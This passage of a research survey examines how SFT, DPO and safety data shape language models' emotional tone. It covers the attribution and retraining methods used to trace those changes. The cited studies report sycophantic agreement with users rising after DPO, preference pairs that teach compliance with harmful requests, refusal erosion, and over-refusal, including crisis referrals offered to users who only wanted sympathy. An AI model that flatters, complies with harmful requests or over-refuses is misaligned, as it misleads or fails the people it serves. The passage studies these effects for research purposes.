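| Claimed feeling | "I am heartbroken to hear that she has died." |
| Denial | "As an AI, I do not feel grief myself." |

Reward models usually learn from pairs in such a way that the difference between two scores gives a probability:

$$P(\text{empathetic reply preferred}) = \sigma\big(r_{\text{empathy}} - r_{\text{flat}}\big)$$

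A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the empathetic reply about a 60% chance of winning. One message is weak evidence, so the test needs at least a hundred, with a confidence interval computed by resampling them. The difference also needs to be compared with another effect, such as how much the score drops when the advice contains a mistake. If a mistake lowers the score by 3 points and empathy raises it by 0.4, empathy would change which reply wins only when the two are otherwise close.

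It is hard to build pairs of replies that differ only in empathy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) built a benchmark of paired replies with comparable practical content and balanced length, and toned down stock apologies and reassurances, so that the replies in each pair differed in how well they acknowledged the user's emotion. People then rated the replies from 1 to 5 to confirm which one was more empathetic.

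The result is evidence about the DPO stage only if the reward model learned from the same kind of pairs, which the researcher can check on the model's page. A more direct test is to have GPT-4o rate the same replies with Ai2's published rating prompt, because Ai2 used GPT-4o's ratings to build the Tülu 3 pairs. However, the current GPT-4o may differ from the version Ai2 used.

The instructions given to an LLM judge can affect how often the trained model agrees with users inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with rubrics that emphasised these values and with matched rubrics that suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the rubrics that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. Randomly chosen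 values had effects in both directions, so a rubric that mentions a kind value doesn't always produce a more agreeable model.

### Activation differences, step by step

A judge reads the text, but a model may pick up patterns in it that a judge overlooks. The activation-difference method therefore looks at how the model itself represents the training examples. For a trait such as warmth, it has four steps:

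1. Collect prompts that each have a warm reply and a neutral one. Run both through the model, average the activations at one layer over the words of each reply, and subtract the neutral average from the warm one. The result is a direction $v$ for warmth.
2. Test the direction by adding it to the activations while the model writes. Its replies should become warmer, and subtracting it should make them cooler.
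3. Run both replies of each training pair $i$ through the checkpoint from before the stage, and subtract: $d_i=\bar a(x_i,y_w)-\bar a(x_i,y_l)$, where $\bar a$ is the average activation over the reply.
4. Project each difference onto the direction and average over all $N$ pairs:

$$s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{d_i\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Let $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, which has length 1, and suppose three pairs have the differences $(1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(2,1)$. Their projections are 0.6, −0.8 and 2.0. The average is 0.6, so the set pushes towards warmth although the second pair pushes against it.

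SFT examples have no rejected reply, so the usual substitute is the reply the model would have given before training. This makes $d_i$ the difference between the demonstration and that reply.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, applied a simpler version to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. They projected the datasets from every stage of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 onto a sycophancy direction. The average projection was similar for SFT and preference data in two of the three families, but there was far more SFT data, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT sets. They rightly call this evidence suggestive rather than causal, since an SFT example and a preference pair don't change a model by the same amount.

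They also ran a benchmark on each checkpoint, which comes close to measuring empathy at each stage. Two of the four rates in its social score measure how often a reply emotionally validates the user. The other two measure how often it hedges its advice and how often it accepts the user's framing.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
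| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all of the rise came with SFT. The base scores cover only coherent replies, so incoherent ones can't skew them, but the average could still hide a change in validation if hedging changed in the opposite direction.

### Predicting a change before training

Sun, Conmy and Engels tested whether activation differences can predict how training on a dataset will change a model. They studied the 265 values whose ranking they had followed through Olmo's training. They computed a direction for each value from the sample replies in their questionnaire, projected the preference data onto all 265 directions, and predicted that the values with the highest projections would rise most. The predicted changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the changes measured after DPO, where 1 would mean an identical order. Using 1% of a dataset gave similar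 predictions. Activations gave the most consistent signal across the models they tested, but a text-embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text without using the trained model's activations, did better for SFT.

The "emotions versus logic" axis they found among the value directions may be the most useful part for studying emotion, because they could place individual datasets along it. A researcher could do the same with each source in the Tülu 3 mixture, to see whether WildChat shifts the model towards emotion while the instruction-following pairs shift it towards logic. The axis is coarse, however. It describes which considerations a reply favours, so a shift along it could mean more empathy, more claimed feelings or more talk about relationships.

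Sun and colleagues describe their results as somewhat inconclusive, and several of their doubts apply directly to emotion:

- **A projection means little by itself.** A direction may contain a generic component that almost any preferred reply shares, such as fluency. They could compare values with one another, but couldn't say from a positive projection that a value would rise.
- **Refusal may explain much of the success.** Many values rise and fall together depending on how often the model refuses, so a method that detects only a change in refusals would also score well.
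- **The method predicts order, not size.** A dataset that makes a model slightly warmer and one that makes it gushing could produce the same ranking.
- **The model's own replies matter.** In one dataset the preferred replies were safer than the rejected ones, yet Olmo became less safe, because even the preferred replies were much less safe than what it would have written itself.

Olmo's remarks about being tested followed the same pattern during DPO. Their rate moved towards the overall rate in the preference data, even though the difference between preferred and rejected replies pointed the other way. A count of emotional language should therefore record three rates on the same prompts: in the preferred replies, the rejected replies and the replies of the checkpoint before DPO. If a model already writes plainly, training it on pairs that prefer mild distress to severe distress could make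 its replies more distressed.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, dropped the need to choose a trait in advance. They work mostly at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, and they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. For every pair in Olmo 3's preference data, they recorded which features were active in each reply. They then grouped related features, grouped pairs whose replies covered similar topics, and calculated

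$$\Delta_{k,m}=\mathbb{E}_{i\in B_k}[u_{i,m}]-\mathbb{E}_{i\notin B_k}[u_{i,m}]$$

Here $u_{i,m}$ is the share of features in group $m$ that are active in the preferred reply of pair $i$, minus the share active in the rejected reply, and $B_k$ is a group of pairs on a similar topic. Subtracting the average outside the group matters because preferred replies are often longer, and longer replies activate more features of every kind.

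To check the predictions, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's data and compared its replies before and after DPO. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed ones ($R^2=0.9$). A second version of the method, which started from kinds of prompt instead of kinds of reply, reached an $R^2$ of 0.58, probably because many of its prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data. These results are strong, but the test prompts came from the preference data itself, so the results don't show how well the method predicts replies to unfamiliar messages.

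Bhalla and colleagues also tested emotional tone directly. They rewrote the SFT replies for 5% of prompts to sound cheerful, and for 5% of the DPO prompts they wrote new pairs with a cheerful preferred reply and a neutral rejected one. The resulting model was more cheerful on ordinary test prompts, so a small share of consistently emotional examples can change a model's general tone. Deleting the most cheerful words from the data before training removed the trait less reliably than methods that acted on the model or its reward, because cheerfulness is spread across a whole reply.

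### From a behaviour back to the pairs

Unlike prediction, which runs from data to behaviour, attribution starts from an observed behaviour and ranks the training examples by how much they seem to have contributed to it. Xiao and Aranguri did this for the harmful compliance they had found in OLMo 2 after DPO. They took 150 prompts on which the SFT checkpoint behaved well and the DPO checkpoint didn't, ran both replies through the SFT checkpoint, and averaged the differences between their activations to get a direction for the change. When they added this direction to the SFT checkpoint's activations, up to 29% of its replies to such prompts became harmful, which confirmed that they had the right direction.

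They then ranked all the preference pairs by the cosine similarity between this direction and each pair's difference $d_i$. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred reply went along with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. To test whether these pairs caused the shift, they changed the data and repeated the whole DPO stage.

| Change to the 378,341 pairs | Harmful replies after retraining |
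|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 at random | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 ranked highest by activations | 2.9% |
| Remove the 30,000 ranked highest by an LLM judge | 3.6% |
| Swap preferred and rejected in 30,000 at random | 5.0% |
| Swap preferred and rejected in the 30,000 ranked highest by activations | 1.7% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping them cut it by 78%. The comparison with random pairs supports the first figure but weakens the second, because swapping random pairs removed about a third of the behaviour. Swaps on this scale also reduced the model's mathematics score. The LLM judge did nearly as well as the activations at 30,000 pairs, and better when Xiao and Aranguri removed only 3,000. A plain judge is therefore a strong alternative when the behaviour is visible in the text. Grouping the pairs by the model that wrote the preferred reply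 worked best. Removing every pair from the four most over-represented models reduced the rate of the behaviour to 1.2%.

The same procedure would work for emotion. A researcher would collect messages that the SFT checkpoint answers flatly and the DPO checkpoint answers warmly, or the reverse, and rank the pairs against the average difference.

Ai2 (2026) describes a similar result from Goodfire's work on Olmo 3, which traced part of a rise in harmful compliance to individual pairs that ranked compliance above refusal. Goodfire's method also found a preference for one kind of crude fan fiction, which nobody had thought to test for. The fan-fiction case shows a limit of tracing within one stage. When Bhalla and colleagues deleted those pairs and repeated DPO, the model still showed some of the behaviour. They found a much larger group of such examples in the SFT data, and think DPO amplified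 what the model had already learned there. Deleting effusive condolences from the preference data could fail in the same way if the model learned the habit from GPT-4's replies in SFT.

### A change in tone without emotional examples

All these methods assume that some training examples show the trait, but Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found a shift for which almost none do. Language models mostly answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but they pick Brooks when asked to recommend one. In 26 product categories with this kind of split, Parikh gave each checkpoint a short list of brands, started its reply with "I'd pick", and measured the probability of each brand. After SFT, the probability of picking the recommended brand over the famous one was within six points of the base model's. DPO then raised it by 24 points in OLMo 3 7B, 16 in OLMo 3.1 32B and 11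 in Tülu 3 8B.

Olmo 3's preference data contains about 260,000 pairs. Among requests for a recommendation in these categories, the preferred reply names the favoured brand three times and the rejected reply names it once. The change also affected answers to questions unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B picked pesto 5% of the time as a base model, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO.

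These figures are probabilities. Sampled replies mostly match them, except in OLMo 3 7B, whose actual picks hardly moved until reinforcement learning. The cause of the shift is also unclear. Parikh suspects that the models that judged the pairs caused it, and in Tülu 3 the picks moved 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). In the OLMo models, picks didn't move reliably towards the brands recommended by Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of the preferred replies.

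A second case, which includes retraining experiments, is *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. An LLM judge found slightly less agreement with the user in the preferred replies (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%), so a count of the kind described above would have predicted no increase. Retraining without 60,000 pairs chosen with Xiao and Aranguri's method did not reduce the increase.

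The shift came from a difference between the models that wrote the replies. Half of the pairs prefer a reply by Qwen3 32B to one by Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model gives way to objections 22.5 times as often. A model trained on these pairs alone gave way 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% after training on them with the labels reversed. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on replies from different pairs of writers. The log ratio of the two writers' rates, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. SFT on the preferred replies alone gave less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect depends on the contrast between preferred and rejected replies.

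Yang and colleagues found a much smaller change in the same OLMo checkpoints, from 60.5% to 63.8% during DPO. They used open-ended problems in mathematics and medicine, with up to four increasingly forceful objections, while Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, a single objection and an instruction to answer briefly. Two measures with the same name may need different explanations, so a search for causes should start from the exact prompts that showed the shift.

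Neither case concerns emotion, but the mechanism isn't specific to brands or flattery. If Qwen3 32B consoles people more warmly than Qwen3 0.6B does, training on pairs that prefer the 32B model's replies might make a model slightly warmer, even if the pairs are about tax forms. Another quick check is therefore to run the emotion prompts on the models that wrote the training replies. Suppose the writer of the preferred replies claims a feeling in 1% of its answers and the writer of the rejected ones does so in 8%. The log ratio of these rates is −2.1, so a fall in claimed feelings after DPO would not be surprising, even if the pairs never mention feelings.

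### What counts as a successful trace

A high projection, a large gap or a good prediction identifies suspects. The proof is in retraining from the same checkpoint with the suspect examples removed or reversed, and seeing the shift disappear. The share of the shift that an edit undoes is

$$U=\frac{M_{\text{DPO}}-M_{\text{edited}}}{M_{\text{DPO}}-M_{\text{SFT}}}$$

where $M_{\text{edited}}$ is the measure after DPO on the edited data. Xiao and Aranguri's removal reaches about 63%, because the SFT checkpoint almost never showed the behaviour. Reversing the Qwen pairs gives about 150%, since the rate ended below where it began. A value near 100% is what a trace of emotional language should aim for, and the formula is useful only when the shift in the denominator is clearly larger than the difference between two training runs with different seeds.

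To test whether particular preference pairs caused a shift in claimed feelings during Tülu 3's DPO stage, a convincing study would train four versions from the SFT checkpoint: one on the full data, one without the suspect pairs, one without an equal number of random pairs, and one with the preference labels on the suspect pairs reversed. With three seeds each, that makes 12 runs. Removing random pairs should leave the shift in place. Benchmark scores should stay about the same, because a drop may mean that the edit weakened the training. SFT data has no preference labels to reverse, so for a shift at that stage, the fourth version would use suspect replies that another model has rewritten to remove the claimed feeling, leaving the rest of the text alone.

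If removing the suspected examples does nothing, the next run should reverse all the preference pairs from two particular writers. If that reverses the shift, as it did for sycophantic agreement, no list of individual examples will explain it, and the remedy is to choose writers who use emotional language in similar ways. If reversing the pairs changes nothing either, the preference contrast is probably not the cause, and the search should move back to the SFT data.

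## Separating the effect of safety training

Comparing released checkpoints can't isolate the effect of safety training, because Ai2 mixes the safety examples with each stage's other data. An example with invented figures for an SFT stage illustrates what this comparison misses.

| Data in the stage | Replies with a claimed feeling afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30% |
| General data only | 20% |
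| Safety data only | 2% |
| Both | 8% |

A release contains only the 30% and 8% models, so a researcher would have to train the other two. Adding the safety data to the general data lowers the rate by 12 points, from 20% to 8%, while training on the safety data alone lowers it by 28 points, from 30% to 2%. A developer deciding whether to drop the safety examples from a mixture needs the 12-point figure, and someone studying what the examples teach needs the 28-point one.

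Developers also make models safer by deleting data, and leaving out the safety datasets doesn't restore what they deleted. For Olmo 3's reasoning data, Ettinger and colleagues removed WildChat prompts and replies that the dataset's metadata marked as unsafe. The filter removed about 15% of the conversations reused from Tülu 3 and 48% of the newly added ones. Some of the removed conversations may have involved users who were in despair or describing abuse, so the filter could have changed how the model responds to strong emotion.

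### Three designs

| Design | Comparison | What it estimates | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-out run | The same stage with and without the safety examples | The effect of safety data within that mixture | An equal number of updates in both runs |
| Safety-only stage | One checkpoint before and after further training on safety data alone | What the safety examples teach by themselves | A stage of the same size on other data |
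| Matched branches | Models whose training differs only in one block of safety text | How safety text changes a model's response to later stages | Ordinary text in the same block |

Researchers have used all three to study refusal or related values. No published study appears to have used any of them on emotional language.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) includes a safety-only run, with SFT on multilingual safety data but not the general instruction data. The paper measures both safety and over-refusal, because the instruction tuning that made models harder to attack also made them refuse more harmless requests.

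The preference-tuning version of this design can run short of data. In the same project, the researchers built pairs only from replies by the model they were training, a fine-tuned Apertus 8B. The SFT data had 91,642 harmful examples, but they got only 1,758 pairs for harmful prompts, because the model never complied with most of them and so gave no bad reply to reject. A study of denials would have the same problem if a checkpoint denied having feelings every time, because none of its replies would claim a feeling and there would be nothing to pair with the denials.

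A dataset's name is also a poor guide to its effect. Sun and colleagues saw Olmo become less safe when trained on the harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF. They also trained Olmo's SFT checkpoint on a sample of its own preference data, once with the released labels and once with the labels reversed. The reversed labels made the model safer and changed its values more than the released labels did. The same replies can therefore have a larger effect with the labels one way than the other, depending on where the model starts. A safety-only stage could seem to have little effect on denials simply because the starting checkpoint already denies nearly everything.

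### Removing the safety data from Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues trained a version of the 8B SFT model without CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. The average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The other eleven scores changed by −1.9 to +1.1 points, and the win rate on AlpacaEval stayed at 12.4. They concluded that the safety data was "generally orthogonal" to the rest of the mixture.

That conclusion covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, instruction-following and chat quality, but none of the benchmarks measures tone. The unchanged AlpacaEval score is a weak hint that ordinary chat replies didn't change much, but a judge could rate two equally useful replies the same even if only one was warm.

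Without any of the safety collections, the model still scored 74.7 on safety, above the 70.7 of the older Tülu 2 SFT model, so some cautious behaviour came from elsewhere. GPT-4's replies in WildChat are an obvious candidate, although removing WildChat alone raised the safety score from 93.1 to 95.2. Lambert and colleagues report no run without both WildChat and the safety collections. GPT-4 probably denied having feelings in some of WildChat's ordinary conversations. If it did, a model trained without CoCoNot could still learn the denial.

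A study of emotion would need to change two details of this design. First, dropping the three collections removes 110,983 of the 939,344 prompts, which at Tülu 3's batch size and two passes over the data cuts the run from about 14,700 updates to about 12,900. Extra steps on the remaining data would restore the length. Second, removing all three collections at once takes away training in both refusing and not refusing. CoCoNot includes contrastive prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble ones the model should decline, and Lambert and colleagues found that these helped to prevent over-refusal.

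Preference tuning has no equivalent run. Lambert and colleagues tried a preference mixture with a separate CoCoNot component, and the model trained on it averaged 61.17 on their benchmarks, against 62.27 for the best mixture. The final mixtures don't list that component, but they may include CoCoNot prompts reused from SFT.

### Safety scores by stage

Ettinger and colleagues publish safety scores for Olmo 3's SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Latif, Dailey and colleagues independently tested twelve 7B checkpoints on two sets of harmful requests. Each checkpoint answered each request once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the final answer as safe or unsafe.

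| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |

DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches. Reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but neither final model was as safe as the Instruct SFT checkpoint. Because that checkpoint was trained from the Think SFT model, comparing the two shows that the Instruct SFT stage lowered the unsafe rate by 5.9 points on SORRY-Bench and 9.0 on AILuminate.

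A change in a model's safety score is not necessarily due to safety data. The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, so none of them trained on the safety examples in those stages. On SORRY-Bench, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the RL-Zero version trained to follow instructions and 55.7% for the version trained on general tasks. There is no reason to expect tone to be more stable than safety scores when models train without safety demonstrations.

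Tülu 3 shows the same weakening during DPO. The 70B model's safety score fell from 94.4 after SFT to 89.0 after DPO and 88.3 in the final model, and the 8B model's score fell similarly. If a habit such as denying feelings is part of the model's safety behaviour, it should therefore be strongest after SFT and weaker after DPO.

Neither set of scores can test this directly, because an abrupt refusal counts the same as a kind one, and a warm harmful answer counts the same as a cold one.

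### Branches that differ in a window of safety text

Comparing two models after SFT isn't enough to show that safety text had no effect. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, which had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from one source: general web text, web text with a different filter, writing about norms and model behaviour, mathematics, synthetic educational text, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of them. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included safety examples, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs.

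After SFT, the branches were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction-following and capability. Lu and colleagues then measured how much refusal of harmful requests each branch lost during DPO. They call the loss "erosion", and "protection" is how much less a branch lost than the web-text branch:

$$E(c)=R_{\text{SFT}}(c)-R_{\text{DPO}}(c),\qquad P(c)=E(\text{web})-E(c)$$

Here $R$ is the share of harmful requests that branch $c$ refuses.

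| Test | Lost by the web branch | Lost by the safety branch | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The figures are percentage points, averaged over three seeds, and the average protection varied by only 0.9 points between seeds. The other four branches had little or no protection. Safety text protected the model only when it came last, not when web text followed it. The effect also appeared in a second model family, and under reinforcement learning that rewarded only finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned that task equally well, but the web branch lost far more of its refusals.

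This is direct evidence about refusal but only indirect evidence about emotion. It shows that the effect of different safety data can be undetectable after SFT and appear only when the next stage starts to weaken a behaviour. A team that tests only the SFT models might find the same rate of denials with and without safety data, and miss a difference that would have appeared after DPO. The erosion formula works for any measure in the prompt set, with $R$ replaced by, for example, the denial rate or the empathy score.

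The effect may be much smaller in full-sized training. In these branches, the window was about 1% of all the text the model had been trained on. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on the same 500 million tokens after it had already been trained on about 4 trillion, the protection fell almost to zero. But Olmo 3's mid-training mixture has 100 billion tokens, 200 times as many as their window, so the last block of text a released base model is trained on can still be large.

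### The refusal confound

Safety training changes how often a model refuses, and refusals have a tone of their own. A measure of emotional language can therefore move just because refusals became more or less common. If $r$ is the refusal rate, $R$ the average emotion score of refusals and $A$ the average score of other replies, the overall score is $M=rR+(1-r)A$. Its change from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint 1 splits exactly into two parts:

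$$M_1-M_0=\underbrace{(r_1-r_0)(R_1-A_1)}_{\text{more or fewer refusals}}+\underbrace{r_0(R_1-R_0)+(1-r_0)(A_1-A_0)}_{\text{change within each kind of reply}}$$

Suppose refusals of sensitive requests average 3 out of 10 for empathy and other replies average 6, both before and after a training stage. If the refusal rate rises from 5% to 25%, the overall score drops from 5.85 to 5.25, although neither type of reply became less empathetic. Users who now get refusals do receive less empathetic replies than before, so a study should report how much of the change comes from more refusals and how much from changes within each type of reply.

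Sun and colleagues ran into this problem in their study of Olmo's values. For each value, they had reference replies that strongly favoured it, and they calculated how many of those replies were refusals. Respect for intellectual property, for example, scores high because the natural way to show it is to decline a request. They compared these refusal scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. Values with high refusal scores tended to rank high for Claude models, but there was a strong tendency for them to rank low for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of the apparent difference in values could be summed up by whether the model refuses in general.

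To remove the confound, Sun and colleagues generated a new test set. They changed the instructions so that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer the questions and none of the reference replies was a refusal. Olmo's value changes on this set still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly. They conclude that a broader tendency towards safety links these values even when the model never refuses.

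Measuring how safety training affects emotional language requires prompts that neither model refuses, but those may not be enough. Safety training might make a model more cautious, so that it answers "my dog died today" in a more guarded way without declining anything. To detect that effect, a team needs to compare the model with a leave-out run, trained without the safety examples, on those prompts. Without this comparison, a guarded reply after SFT could just as easily reflect the style of whoever wrote the general chat examples.

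### Is denial of feeling a learned refusal?

Denial of feeling is the shift most likely to come specifically from safety data, because a model would naturally decline one of CoCoNot's humanizing requests by saying that it has no feelings or experiences.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) has the best evidence for this view, although it tests whether a model can detect a concept added to its activations, not whether it feels sad. The researchers computed a direction in a model's activations for a concept such as "bread", added it while the model was running, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. In control trials they added nothing. Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 10.8% of the trials with an injection and in none of the controls.

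The researchers suspected that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this keeps them from reporting what they otherwise could. To test this, they removed the "refusal direction", a pattern in the activations that earlier research had tied to refusing requests. Gemma's detection rate rose to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose to 7.3%. Four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave similar results. Detection also rose substantially when the researchers fine-tuned models on preference pairs that favored affirming thoughts and internal states over denying them, as would be expected if the denials are learned.

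Correct detections rose by 53 points and false alarms by about 7, so a greater willingness to say yes doesn't fully explain the result. But the study doesn't show that refusal is the whole cause. The researchers found a separate circuit in Gemma that produces a default "No" to the question, and it remained after they removed the refusal direction. They also had to use a weaker injection than in their main experiments, because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths.

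The stage at which the "No" appears is harder to explain by safety training. When the researchers put the same question to the released checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B, the base model and the SFT checkpoint both often claimed to detect a thought when there was none. These false alarms dropped to about 0% only after DPO. Refusal of harmful requests usually weakens at that stage, judging by the drop in safety scores in the smaller Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models.

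They also retrained the SFT checkpoint on 5,000 preference pairs under different conditions. They measured the rate of "yes" answers with an injection minus the rate without one, in percentage points.

| Version of Olmo 3.1 32B | Difference |
|---|---|
| Released SFT checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Further SFT on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

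The contrast between preferred and rejected replies again produces the effect, and no single domain of the preference data was necessary, including whichever one held the safety pairs. When the researchers left out one domain at a time, the difference stayed between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on any one domain alone gave a difference of +3.8 to +14.9.

### The bias towards "no"

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested the safety explanation on the same model, Olmo 3.1 32B. They disturbed its activations while it read one sentence, by setting random entries to zero (dropout) or adding random noise, and then asked it whether a perturbation had been applied. The model rarely said yes, although it could pick out the disturbed sentence from a pair with high accuracy. One possible reason was that safety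 tuning discourages models from reporting on themselves.

To check, they replaced the question with others unrelated to the model. Some had a clear answer, such as whether the sentence was in French, and others had no clear answer, such as whether a coin the user tossed earlier had landed on heads. They ran the test and its controls at every training stage.

- The base model answered the perturbation question at chance.
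- After SFT, "yes" became more common as the disturbance got stronger.
- DPO made "yes" rarer at every strength, and reinforcement learning lowered it a little further.
- On questions with no correct answer, the fall in "yes" after DPO was even larger.
- On questions whose answer was plainly yes, DPO changed nothing.

Fornasiere and colleagues therefore reject the safety explanation. DPO raised the model's criterion, the amount of evidence it needed before saying yes to anything, without reducing its sensitivity to the disturbance.

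A general bias toward answering "no" is a serious problem for any study that counts denials with yes-or-no questions. A model can't check its answer to "Do you feel sad?" If it says "no" more often after DPO, it may have learned something about itself, or it may have learned to say "no" whenever it is unsure. The same bias could partly explain why false alarms disappeared at the same stage of the same model in the injected-thought experiment.

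The two explanations make different predictions if the researcher also asks the question the other way round.

| Question | If the model learned to deny feelings | If it learned to say "no" when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you ever feel lonely?" | "No" more often | "No" more often |
| "Are you incapable of loneliness?" | "Yes" more often | "No" more often |
| "I tossed a coin this morning. Was it heads?" | No change | "No" more often |

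Both effects are likely present, and log-odds can separate their sizes. Suppose "no" to the loneliness question rises from 40% to 80% during DPO, a log-odds change of +1.79, while "no" to the coin question rises from 50% to 75%, a change of +1.10. The difference, about 0.69, is then specific to feelings. This assumes that the general bias affects both questions equally, which the reversed question helps to check.

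A bias towards "no" can't explain a denial like "As an AI, I don't have feelings" in reply to "What was the hardest part of your week?", because that question doesn't invite a yes or a no. SFT is still a plausible source of these full-sentence denials, while the Olmo 3.1 results make DPO the more likely source of the bare "No". The two forms need separate counts because different training stages could increase them.

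None of these experiments scored ordinary denials of emotion at each stage. The refusal direction in Gemma and similar models and the pairs that affirm inner states are evidence for a safety-specific cause, while the timing and the controls in Olmo are evidence against it. Both conclusions could be right if Google trained Gemma on many examples of denial and Ai2 trained Olmo on few, but Google's data isn't public.

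### Other shifts that safety data might cause

| Possible shift | Test |
|---|---|
| More apologetic tone | Correct the model's mistake on a harmless task, and count apologies in models trained with and without safety data |
| More referrals to helplines | Send messages that get steadily more serious, and find the point at which referrals begin |
| Less distress under pressure | Reject the model's answers to impossible puzzles over eight turns, and score its reasoning and its final answers separately |

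The evidence on apologies is indirect. Lu and colleagues detected refusals by searching the first 300 characters of a reply for ten phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A second classifier agreed with the phrase search on 97% to 99% of replies. When DPO removed refusals, it must have removed many of these stock openings too, so apologies to people making harmful requests probably became rarer. These studies don't show whether safety data makes a model apologize more for an arithmetic mistake.

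No study here measures referrals to helplines. The closest result is that "trauma responsiveness" rose during Olmo's SFT and fell during DPO, but this is weak evidence of what the model tells a particular user. A test of referrals could start with "My dog died today", go on to "My dog died and I can't stop crying", and end with "My dog died and I don't see the point of going on". A referral is appropriate for the last message. If a model already offers crisis numbers at the first, it has learned something like over-refusal in emotional conversations, which hurts users who only wanted sympathy.

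The evidence of a shift is strongest for muted distress, since OLMo's assistant was calmer than its base model, but nothing ties that shift to the safety data. Muted distress is also the easiest candidate to test cleanly, because models rarely refuse number puzzles. For a model that shows its reasoning, it matters that the reasoning and the final answer are scored separately, because a composed answer could follow despairing reasoning. Latif and colleagues judge the two independently for harmful content, since a refusal can follow harmful reasoning.

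### One experiment for all four

One set of runs on Tülu 3 8B could test denials, apologies, referrals and distress together. The SFT stage would be run on four versions of the data, with the same number of updates each time: the full mixture, the mixture without CoCoNot, the mixture without WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, and the mixture without any of the three. If CoCoNot's humanizing examples cause the denials, removing CoCoNot should reduce them and removing the other two collections should not. If the denials come from a general habit of refusing, removing the two larger collections should reduce them more than removing CoCoNot does.

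Every SFT model should then go through the same DPO stage, because Lu and colleagues found that differences between models can stay hidden until then. The preference pairs, including any safety pairs, would be identical for all four versions, so that only the SFT data varies. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B SFT model on 32 GPUs for six hours and ran its DPO stage on eight GPUs for ten hours, a total of 272 GPU-hours. With three seeds per version, the whole experiment needs about 3,300 GPU-hours, which is very little for a laboratory but a lot for a student.

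If denials remain just as common without any of the safety collections, the model may have learned them from GPT-4's replies in WildChat's ordinary conversations, so the next run should remove denials from those replies.
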